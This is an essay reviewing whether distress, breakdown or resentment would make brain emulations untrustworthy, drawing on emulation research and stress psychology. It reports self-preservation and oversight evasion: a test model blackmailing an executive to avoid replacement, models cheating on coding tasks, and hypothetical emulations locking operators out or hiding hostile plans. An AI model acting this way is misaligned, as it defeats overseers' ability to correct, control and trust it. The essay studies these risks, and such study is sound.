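# Distress and psychological breakdown as threats to the trustworthiness of brain emulations

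## Why brain emulations are thought trustworthy, and where the doubt comes in

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a software model that reproduces the brain's causal workings. The resulting mind is an emulation, also called an upload, em, sim or digital person. It would remember the original person's life and think, want and act much as that person does.

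Nobody has made a brain emulation, but the idea interests people who work on AI safety because an emulation would combine the powers of software with a human character. Its operators, the people who control the hardware, could copy it, pause it and run it faster than any living brain. Yet it would keep its inherited motivation, meaning the values, attachments and emotional dispositions of the original person. Some writers conclude that emulations could safely hold power that nobody should give to an AI of unknown character.

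An emulation with human motives would probably also have the human capacity to suffer, though, and it would lead a life that no human has led. It might feel distress (pain, fear, loneliness, despair) and still judge well and keep its word. It might suffer a breakdown, as people do in psychosis or severe depression. Or it might stay mentally healthy and resent, with good reason, what its operators do to it. Nobody can yet test directly how likely each of these is, or how far the emulation could still be trusted in each case.

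### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide brain emulation into three parts. Researchers first record activity in a living brain to measure firing rates and synaptic properties that anatomy alone does not reveal. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section, and trace every neuron through the images to produce a connectome, the complete wiring diagram. Finally, they build a computer model, tune it until it reproduces the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can receive sensory input and produce behaviour. Mapping destroys the tissue, so the finished emulation could never be compared directly with the living original.

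Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a memory, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

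Most of the case for trust depends on this distinction. If a copy resembles a trustworthy person only in the situations its makers used to fit it, one can't infer how it will behave when run at a thousand times normal speed in a simulated room. If its behavior has the same causes as the person's, one can at least reason from how that person, or people generally, respond to strange and hard conditions. But this is also a reason for doubt, because a copy accurate enough to keep a person's loyalty would probably keep their capacity for loneliness too.

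Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a brain emulation: a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, timing down to microseconds, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals (dopamine is one) that alter how whole circuits respond. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and its faithfulness is measured by how closely its predictions match the biological brain. The researchers want tests of behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as tests of how well the model predicts neural activity. This seems right for questions of trust, since a model could predict the next second of activity very well and still react to bad news quite differently from the original.

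Brain emulation rests on two philosophical assumptions. The first is that the mind depends on what the brain does, so that anything with the same functional organisation would have the same mind, whatever it was made of. The second is that a computer can carry out that function. If both are true, the builders need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not how a mind arises from them. They would then trust an emulation for the reasons they had to trust the original person, without being able to work out its motives by inspecting the model.

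Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, objects that a wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, which can change what neurons do and how a person feels without altering any connections. Mandelbaum argues that if feeling depends on that biology, uploads may lack it. On this view, uploads without feeling would also lack desires and motivation, and so would do nothing of their own accord.

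An emulation of that kind could not suffer, but it would also lack the human motives that make emulations attractive. An intermediate possibility is a copy that acts exactly as a despairing person would but feels nothing. Its operators would avoid a moral problem, but the copy would still be unreliable.

### The state of the work in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models that combine the wiring with a simulated body now reproduce some of its behaviours. But Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that scientists have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. His colleague Jeffrey Brown adds that researchers have not agreed on what "good enough"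 would mean.

The fruit fly has drawn the most public attention this year. In Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain announced on 3 September 2026 a complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games, and some viewers worried that somebody was torturing it.

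Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The map of the fly brain gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Mineault describes a 2024 simulation by Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron identical parameters and scaled all the connections by one constant, found by trial and error. The simulation could still display simple behaviours, which is impressive but far from reproducing a whole fly. Most of the game-playing demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

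*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a University of Washington group joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a real fly. The group call the result biologically meaningless and offer it as a warning that lifelike behaviour can appear without biological fidelity. If a human emulation passed an interview, people could likewise question whether it faithfully reproduced the original brain.

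The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect mapping a whole mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and its makers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing a complete human map would take more than two zettabytes, over two thousand times the estimate for a mouse.

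On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which they plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Despite the name, the model is not an emulation of anyone, because imaging from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons and the model will pool data from many brains.

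Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has emulated a worm yet. AI that doesn't copy a brain is far ahead, and commercial systems already carry out long, skilled tasks on their own.

### The safety strategy

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, set out the strategy in its classic form. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. Salamon's starting point is that most goals such a machine could have would, if it pursued them with enough power, end in human deaths. Emulations are by comparison "a relatively known quantity", because they begin with human values. (The talk did admit that human values have their downsides, over a picture of marching soldiers.)

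In Salamon's account, the familiarity of emulations is useful because institutions can prepare for something human-like before it arrives. Their speed is useful too. Suppose several groups are racing to build AGI and the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader gets to emulation first and runs its researchers a thousand times faster than a biological brain, its four-year lead gives them four thousand years of subjective time to design safety measures. The emulated researchers would, however, have to live through those years.

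Salamon also noted that operators could test an emulation far more thoroughly than they could any human employee. They could start it from a saved state, watch what it did, restart it, and fit it into a narrow role in a larger system. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out. A person could likewise save a copy of themselves when most productive and reboot from it whenever their mood changed. Salamon joked that Big Brother could do the same to keep a person's goals fixed.

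Restoring an emulation to its last good version seems to be a ready remedy for breakdown, but a healthy mind might resent being treated this way. Salamon was optimistic about the psychology of digital minds, suggesting in the talk that because they are potentially immortal, they may take fewer risks and a longer view.

Other advocates argue from character alone. They reason that a digital person keeps human values, so we can trust that person's judgement as much as any human's. Since digital people would be quick and cheap to consult, they could supervise AI systems much more closely than biological people can. This argument allows for digital criminals and spies, and even for digital workers who need breaks. It requires only that ordinary human trustworthiness survives the move into a computer, which is the point in dispute.

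A more recent version appears in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue between the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and their host. Davidad had presented a plan that might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040. The host summarized its appeal by saying that alignment researchers (those who try to give AI the right goals) need not become more productive if they can be run faster. There might also be a better guarantee that an upload of a human has good motives than that a large language model does. Davidad roughly estimated that the scanning would require 600,000 microscopes and $120 billion, though a faster X-ray method might reduce the cost to $3 billion.

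Sandberg made the best argument for trusting emulations. People roughly understand how human minds work, or at least recognise the signs that something is seriously wrong, and human minds usually fail in human ways. A supervisor who has seen colleagues burn out knows what to look for. This is an advantage over an AI whose failures may be unlike anything people have seen, but it depends on the supervisor keeping up. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human lives through a month in about three quarters of an hour. Sandberg acknowledged that an emulation might be only "humanish", behaving like a human but working differently underneath, and expected experiments on the causes of its responses to settle the question.

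All of these plans need emulations to arrive early enough to matter. Salamon was least certain about this, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon also mentioned that a partly controlled AI might come first and produce emulations, which would then help build a safer successor. Because ordinary AI is so far ahead, that now looks like the likelier way for emulations to play any role in AI safety.

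### The first doubts

The doubt arose in passing, in replies to other people's proposals. When one advocate argued online that digital people deserve ordinary human trust, a reader replied that they might behave unpredictably because of errors in the emulation process or because their surroundings would be so unlike those of biological humans. The reader thought deliberate changes to their minds would make this worse, and digital people could end up less trustworthy than biological ones, at least at first. The advocate conceded some loss of predictability but thought it worth accepting, since a digital person's values are very close to human values and an AI's by default are not.

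That answer is reasonable as a comparison of emulations with AI, but the reader had compared emulations with people. Emulations and AI are both strange kinds of mind, and an emulation may be safer than an AI without being safe enough to leave in charge.

The dialogue on davidad's plan shows how an emulation could go wrong. Davidad argued that human reactions are too fast for chemicals to diffuse very far, so the processing behind them must happen in cell membranes and synapses, and a scan can ignore much of the rest. A reader objected that most of what people care about in a mind takes minutes or longer. Mood is surely one of these slower processes. A model built to get quick thinking right could get temperament wrong, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely omit neuromodulation. The dialogue's host also recalled davidad saying that an early upload might resemble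 the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

The strange surroundings also came up in a separate online discussion about whether emulations could improve themselves into superintelligence. One participant wondered, as a side note, how very long subjective time and relative isolation would affect the mental health of uploaded modern humans. Another doubted this was a problem, because bands of foragers were small and anyone able to run one emulation could soon run a small group. The first participant replied that whoever had the technology first might have to choose between uploading a lone human, whatever the psychological effects, and waiting. The operators could pause the emulation between conversations with biological people, but each pause would lose some of the speed that made it useful.

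The rejoinder was that hardware fast enough to run one emulation far above human speed could run ten at a tenth of that speed for about the same cost. The arithmetic is fair, and it means that an emulation would rarely have to be completely alone. But adding companions on the same hardware slows every emulation down. The four thousand years come from speed, so an operator in a race would always have a reason to keep companions few. The comparison with foragers also concerns only the size of the group and leaves out how long its members would have only each other.

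Little has been written on whether distress or psychological breakdown would make brain emulations less trustworthy. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality. Salamon's talk covers totalitarian control, competition and the takeover of the economy by clans of copies, but not whether the copies would stay sane. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, asks what would give a virtual life satisfaction or purpose and how it could escape virtual equivalents of suffering, but he is discussing the appeal of uploading, not trust. Because there are no emulations to study, the evidence has to come from people in extreme situations, and its worth depends on how far an emulation would resemble them.

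The conditions that might cause distress, breakdown or resentment are these:

- **High speed:** an emulation may live through centuries while its operators live through months.
- **Isolation:** it may have few companions, or none, who run at its own speed.
- **No biological body:** it may lack hunger, touch, tiredness and sleep, or have only crude substitutes.
- **Mass copying:** operators may start thousands of identical minds from one saved state, all with the same weak points.
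- **Deletion:** a copy made for a single task may know that it will end when the task does.
- **Operator control:** other people can pause, restart or alter it without asking.
- **Faults and edits:** errors in the scan or model, or deliberate changes, may impair the mind from its first moment.

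## How distress could make a trusted mind untrustworthy

Harsh conditions would matter to an emulation for its own sake, but they bear on trust only if they change what it does. One can set out the worry that they would as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People would trust emulations with power because emulations keep human motivation.
2. Human motivation brings the capacity for distress with it.
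3. Emulated life contains conditions under which humans suffer or break down.
4. Distress, breakdown or resentment damages competence, predictability or goodwill.
5. So the feature that makes emulations worth trusting also puts that trust in danger.

### From human motives to fragility

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, lists three reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for preferring emulations to other routes to general AI: people could understand an emulation, it would start with human values, and the world would have time to prepare for it. These reasons closely match Salamon and Sandberg's case. The first two depend on the emulation having human motives, so premise 1 describes this case for trust fairly. Premise 1 would not describe an operator who relied only on pausing, testing and restarting the emulation, as one could with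 any software.

One objection is that human motives were never so trustworthy. The same survey calls them a double-edged sword because they may include aggression and a desire for power. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's suggestion that researchers emulate particularly moral people, but objects that an emulation may turn out less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different. Choosing people of good character therefore offers some protection, but their character was judged under ordinary human conditions.

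Premise 2 requires that loyalty and the capacity to suffer be hard to separate, not just that people have both. There is some reason to think they are. Someone who loves their children would grieve to lose them, and someone who cares about doing a job well will mind failing at it. If such losses and failures couldn't hurt them, it is unclear how much they would still care. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, notes that engineers might choose to build robots without emotions, but says it is difficult to imagine an emulated human brain without them.

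*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, an online essay, relies on functionalism, the assumption behind brain emulation that a mind depends on what the brain does and not on what it is made of. If so, an emulation that repeats the brain's computations also has its mental states, including any distress. One reader replied by describing a "philosophical Vulcan", a creature with rich, humanlike experiences to whom nothing ever feels good or bad. If a Vulcan could be a devoted colleague, loyalty would not require the capacity to suffer. But operators could get a Vulcan only by altering an emulation, so it would not be a faithful copy of anyone, and they would have to ask whether it was still the person they trusted.

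Operators decide most of the conditions of an emulation's life. Perhaps emulations are fragile only when they are badly treated, and operators could prevent breakdowns by providing companionship, rest and a comfortable simulated body. But some of the harsh conditions are what make an emulation useful, and others come from the effort to make it safe.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how safety work could do this. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To find out what Emma really wants, its engineers trick her into thinking she has escaped. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They then stage social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. At first they don't, but further adjustment mostly fixes the problem.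 This stage lasts about ten million subjective years for Emma and just under two years outside.

Emma's story shows why a careful operator might put an emulation through the experiences most likely to turn it against people. Without such a test, the operator wouldn't know whether the emulation's loyalty would survive betrayal. But Bradley and Saad invented Emma to raise ethical questions, so her lapse isn't evidence that a real emulation would lapse. She also isn't a copy of one trusted person.

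The conditions must also affect an emulation roughly as they affect people. Another reader of the *Anchor* essay doubted this about pain. Some human pain warns of injury, but an emulation that knew what it was would realise that its pain protected nothing and was there for realism. Over time, the reader thought, its attitudes would diverge from the original person's. It might learn to disregard the pain or take it as an insult.

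Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. People still go to work in pain and keep promises while grieving. We need evidence from humans to judge how often strain makes people behave worse, but that evidence will be hard to interpret if distress, breakdown and resentment are lumped together, because they do different kinds of damage.

### Pain, psychosis and resentment

Suppose an emulation runs a city's water supply, and a fault in its simulated body gives it constant pain in one hand. It knows the operators didn't intend this and are looking for the fault. The pain may make it less competent, because it tires sooner and makes more mistakes. But it is as well disposed as ever, and its supervisors can predict its behavior about as well as they could that of a colleague with a bad back. They should lighten its work and fix the fault. If they dismissed it simply because it was suffering, they would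 lose a loyal worker without improving safety.

An example in *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture on blame and free will, suggests why such an emulation might bear no grudge. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. For Strawson, resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that people see in others' actions towards them, so the amount of pain doesn't determine whether they will feel it.

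Now suppose that the hand is fine but the emulation becomes psychotic. It is convinced that intruders are forging the operators' messages, so it locks the operators out of the controls to protect the city. Its intentions are as good as before, but its judgement has failed, and its supervisors can no longer predict what it will do because it is responding to events that never happened. Its good intentions may even make matters worse, since an emulation that believes it is saving lives will not give up easily.

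Strawson observed that people tend to stop resenting someone they come to see as deranged. They adopt what he called the objective attitude and regard the person as someone to manage, treat or perhaps avoid. They can talk to the person but can at most pretend to reason with them. This attitude suits a psychotic emulation. Its operators should pause it and perhaps restore an earlier state, and it might thank them once it was well.

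A sane emulation with a grievance is harder to deal with. Suppose the operators promised never to reset it without asking, and it discovers they have reset it forty times without asking and wiped its memory each time. They point to a contract the original person signed before the scan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether an emulation must honour a contract it didn't sign. The question is harder here because this emulation would remember signing it. The emulation decides that the operators despise it. It keeps running the water supply perfectly while it waits for a chance to harm them.

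This emulation is as competent as before, but it has lost its goodwill and now uses its skill for hostile ends. Supervisors could still predict its behavior if they knew what it knew, but it has good reason to hide that from them. Bradley and Saad draw a comparison with a prisoner, who may have strong reasons to follow a prison's rules without sharing its aims. A psychiatric examination would find nothing wrong, because the emulation is not mentally ill.

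Resetting the emulation again would repeat the offence and give the operators another secret to keep. Strawson's lecture suggests better remedies. Some excuses, such as that the offender did not know or had no alternative, soften resentment without treating anyone as ill. Where no excuse will do, the offender can ask for forgiveness, which means admitting that the victim could properly resent the attitude behind the act, and giving up that attitude. Operators can do this only if they treat the emulation as somebody to reason with. If they usually respond to disagreement by pausing and editing the emulation, they are taking the objective attitude to a healthy mind, and it may well resent them for that too.

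Resentment need not lead to revenge. The emulation might be furious with its operators and still look after the city, whose citizens have done it no harm. It might also be angry on behalf of others, even if its operators treat it well. Strawson thought that indignation at the ill-treatment of others belonged to the same part of human nature as resentment, and that someone who felt only resentment would be a kind of moral solipsist.

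*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI. Earlier writers on AI welfare count confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms to AI systems, but these are also standard tools of oversight. An AI that took such harms seriously might shield another AI it was supposed to check. Researchers have not established that this happens in current models, but an emulation would start with a human sense of indignation.

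In practice, these states would also lead to one another. Prolonged pain may cause a breakdown. And if the emulation with the painful hand learns that the operators could have fixed it months ago and did not bother, the pain becomes a grievance. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), another version of Bradley and Saad's paper, claims that a company's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering and not the suffering itself. If that is right, this kind of grievance is quite likely.

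### Whether feeling does the damage

These emulations might be no safer if they felt nothing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a computer duplicate of a brain in which each neuron has a stand-in that gives exactly the same outputs for the same inputs. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. If they are right, the duplicate has no experiences, but it still functions just as the brain did.

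If this duplicate goes through the psychotic episode, every neural event that led the feeling mind to its delusion has a counterpart in the duplicate. It therefore also comes to act as if the messages are forged, and it locks the operators out at the same moment. If the operators break their promises to it, it will plot the same revenge. All this follows from how Chalmers defines the duplicate and is not a discovery about brains. But it shows that the fragility lies in the functional organisation, so an operator who learned for certain that an emulation felt nothing would have just as much reason to watch it.

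If the emulation is sentient, its suffering matters morally and it can have legitimate grievances. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma, including destroying copies of her, deceiving her, brainwashing her and making her work without pay. An unfeeling duplicate would make the same complaints and be just as hostile, though it would be mistaken on the common view that a thing without experiences cannot be wronged. If the complaints are justified, the operators cannot honestly rebut them, and their own staff may reasonably take the emulation's side.

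Functionalists deny that an unfeeling duplicate could exist. Chalmers, who thinks functionalism is closer to the truth, imagines replacing a person's neurons bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same job. The person behaves normally throughout and reports no change. If the process removed consciousness, it would have to vanish when one tiny part was swapped, or fade while the person kept reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that a full duplicate would very probably be conscious. If so, any real emulation would have feelings as well as a mind that could break down. Imagining an unfeeling duplicate still separates the question of how an emulation will behave from the question of what its operators owe it.

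Others reply that felt experience has effects of its own. They say people pull away from pain because it hurts, and a mind in which nothing hurt would lack that reason. If so, an unfeeling machine could not behave exactly like a suffering person. Chalmers allows for something close to this, since he accepts that no program could duplicate the brain's functioning if neurons do anything that a computer cannot compute. An emulation that lacked feeling for this reason might escape despair, but it might also lack whatever part of human loyalty depends on feeling, which would make its trustworthiness doubtful.

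Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain how consciousness is causally related to people's beliefs about it. They therefore reject integrated information theory, which allows a system to have any degree of consciousness whatever its psychological functions. This requirement counts against treating feeling as a by-product with no effects. A functionalist can meet it by saying that pain has effects because it is part of the brain's causal organisation. This seems the more useful assumption when judging an emulation. If feeling had separate effects that no computer could reproduce, emulations should behave noticeably unlike people, and careful testing might reveal the difference.

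Distress-like states can change a language model's behaviour, even though it remains unsettled whether such models are sentient. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity to find a pattern for each emotion, then strengthened or weakened these patterns to see how its behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised this to 72%, and that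 steering the other way reduced it to zero. More "desperate" activity also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its prose stayed calm and methodical, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that it even has functional emotions, because they see no sign that these patterns reorganise attention, speed up decisions or shift motivation as human fear does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model may simply have absorbed how emotions relate to one another in human writing. These are good reasons not to read human psychology into the results, but the model's behaviour did change. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, matter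 for safety whatever their moral status.

### Compared with whom

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than the other paths to general AI to improve on the present situation. Their psychological fragility therefore counts against them only if the humans or AI systems that would otherwise do the job are less fragile or fail in less harmful ways.

Humans break down and bear grudges too. An emulation begins with the same temperament as the person scanned, so how much riskier it is than that person depends on how much worse its circumstances are and how much damage it could do before anybody noticed. Someone who runs a water supply goes home at night, has friends who would see a change, and can resign. If an emulation has none of this, its operators can't assume it will stay as steady as the person scanned did.

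Some AI systems also show signs of distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine language models various questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning incoherent breakdown. After eight turns, the largest model tested from Google's Gemma family scored 5 or more in over 70% of conversations. Outside Gemma and Google's related Gemini family, the figure was below 1%. Anthropic describes a milder case in its Claude Mythos Preview, which tried 847 times to get a result from a broken tool while activity labelled "desperate" gradually rose. In other cases, such activity rose before the model cheated.

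Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, and the share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of ability. They warn that in more capable models, removing the expressions of emotion may not be enough if the causes remain. Even so, retraining an AI this way raises far fewer ethical concerns than retraining a copy of a person. Stability also varied greatly between models, as it does between people, so an operator choosing between emulations and AI would have to compare particular people with particular models.

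Whether an emulation is the safer choice can also vary with the job and the alternative. If the alternative is an AI whose goals nobody understands, an emulation with a grievance may still be better, because people can find out what it is angry about and put it right. A committee of people who can check one another and be replaced is harder to match. Partial copies of the brain may be the worst option. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that an AI modelled on the brain could lack the safeguards of an exact copy. Such a system might inherit a human capacity for rage without the attachments that usually restrain it.

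## What stress, suffering and grievance do to human conduct

Premise 4 is that distress, breakdown or resentment damages competence, predictability or goodwill. Psychologists can partly test this on living people. Most of their experiments concern acute stress, a single recent shock that soon passes. Two standard methods are the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of judges, and the cold pressor test, in which a volunteer holds a hand or arm in icy water.

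### Thinking and remembering

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments on 2,486 people with no known psychiatric disorder. Executive functions are the abilities that let people plan and pursue goals instead of acting from habit. For each ability, the researchers divided the difference between the average scores of stressed and unstressed people by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

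| Ability | What the tests require | Effect of stress |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and updating it | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule when the old one stops working | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distractions | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Stopping a habitual response | +0.30 |

A minus sign means that stress made people perform worse. These effects are small. At −0.2, the average stressed person does worse than about 58% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress made no difference. The working memory result draws on 34 experiments, but the flexibility result draws on only six, with 280 people in total.

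Stress seems to have made people better at stopping themselves, contrary to what most supervisors would expect. This is the least certain result in the table, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.57. Dang (2017) argued in a commentary that the review had put many of the inhibition tests in the wrong categories. Shields (2017) defended the categories in *Response* as the ones that earlier research supports.

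The effect of stress also depends heavily on the task. It was −0.30 when a test placed a heavy load on working memory, but −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when the load was lighter. Harsher stressors impaired performance more. For a heavy load in the best-controlled experiments, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52, which means the average stressed person does worse than about 70% of unstressed people. An emulation doing routine work under mild strain might therefore perform almost as well as usual. In an emergency that pushed it to the limit of its abilities, when its operators would most need it to think clearly, it could perform considerably worse.

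Leaving cortisol, the best known stress hormone, out of the model might not protect an emulation from these effects. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which volunteers took cortisol. It had no overall effect on executive function, even though the doses raised cortisol levels far more than ordinary stress does. Stress therefore seems to affect executive function at least partly by other routes, and the researchers suggest inflammation as one.

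*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, a more recent experiment, also found that stress impaired working memory, though not inhibition or flexibility. A review described in Neuroscience News' *Stress Hampers Emotional Regulation in Anxiety, Depression & BPD* found that the working memory of people with depressive symptoms is especially vulnerable to stress, even when the symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis. Averages from healthy volunteers may therefore understate how much stress would impair the working memory of an emulation that is already unhappy.

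Laboratory stress is also mild, because volunteers know that it will soon be over. Military survival training comes closer to real fear. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) studied 509 Navy and Marine officers whose training at Fort Bragg included time in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Other US officers played the enemy and put them through high- or low-stress interrogations. A day later the trainees tried to identify their interrogators and guards. In a live line-up, 30% of the high-stress group chose correctly, against 62% of the low-stress group, according to CBS News' *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*. When photographs were shown one after another, the figures were 49% and 76%, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE*.

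These differences are much larger than those in the table, though recognising a face is a different skill from sorting cards by a changing rule. Officers who were absolutely certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts. If the same is true of emulations, operators would have to check an emulation's account against a recording, because asking how sure it was would not reveal which memories were inaccurate.

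Memory researchers disagree about how generally stress impairs memory. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* describes a survey of 73 experts, in which 95% of those who study eyewitnesses and 81% of those who study memory in general agreed that very high stress makes testimony less accurate. But 78% of the general memory experts thought that stress during an event strengthens memory of it, compared with only 32% of the eyewitness experts. Both groups may be partly right. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) pooled 113 studies, and the results suggest that stress can improve memory for things directly related to the stressor if people encounter them at almost the same time as it. An emulation could therefore vividly remember being hurt but be wrong about who hurt it.

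### Taking risks

Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of decisions under stress covered 32 experiments with 1,829 people. It found that stressed people made riskier choices on average, as Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022) report in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks led to smaller rewards, and 0.01 in other tasks. On this evidence, stress makes people slightly more likely to take bad gambles but not bolder in general.

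Results from individual experiments vary widely around that average. Dreyer and colleagues tested 80 students, half of whom had to give a speech describing their own death, count down from 2,043 in seventeens and put an arm in near-freezing water. All the students then spent time in an online chatroom where the researchers' assistants posed as other students, one of whom proposed meeting in person. Stressed students whose cortisol had risen only a little were more likely than unstressed students to offer or agree to meet a stranger, but those whose cortisol had risen sharply were not. In a gambling task, the students with the sharp rise chose more safely than the unstressed students.

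*Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* lists earlier studies in which stressed people gambled more than others, less, or just as much. It attributes some of this inconsistency to a crude measure. Nearly all of these studies only counted how often people gambled, which mixes several mental processes together. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* found fewer risky choices after stress, while *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making* found that stressed people gambled more money.

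The small average effect is mildly reassuring about an emulation's competence, but less so about its predictability. A supervisor who knew only that an emulation was under stress could not tell whether it would become more reckless or more cautious. The supervisor would need to know how that particular person reacts to stress, which the person's ordinary behaviour might not reveal.

### Helping and sharing

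Psychologists have two theories of how stress affects goodwill. According to the fight-or-flight theory, stressed people become anxious and look after themselves. According to the tend-and-befriend theory, they become friendlier because they want support and protection. In *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving*, Azulay, Guy and colleagues (2022) describe both theories and conclude that earlier studies do not consistently favour either.

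The best-known evidence that stress can make people friendlier comes from von Dawans and colleagues, who in 2012 put healthy young men through a group version of the Trier stress test and then had them play games for money. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who may return some of it or keep it all. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* reports that the stressed men were more trusting, more trustworthy and more willing to share than unstressed men. They were no more willing to gamble when no partner was involved, so they had not just become careless with money. They were also no more willing to punish others.

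A later paper, *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior*, compared about a hundred people who faced a social stressor, a physical one (cold water), both or neither. Either stressor alone seemed to reduce trust, trustworthiness and sharing, while the two together brought them back to about the level of the unstressed group. This interaction accounted for roughly 5% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. It is odd that two stressors did less harm than one, and the social stressor alone did not have the effect that von Dawans and colleagues had found. Given these conflicting results, it would be unwise to count on stress to make an emulation more loyal.

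Giving away money in a game also takes little effort, whereas a trusted worker often has to do something tiring for other people's benefit. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* found that stress made people less willing to make this kind of effort. It also cites two earlier findings that may help explain the conflicting results. In one, a rise in cortisol was associated with more generosity among people high in empathy and less among people low in it. In the other, stress widened existing differences in dishonesty. *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a study of 81 people, likewise found signs that the response to stress depends on how much someone normally cares about how much others get.

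If stress exaggerates a person's existing character, that supports the plan to emulate unusually good people. But these experiments were small, and only small sums of money were at stake. A person who is generous with a stranger in a laboratory may still favour their friends or country when they hold real power.

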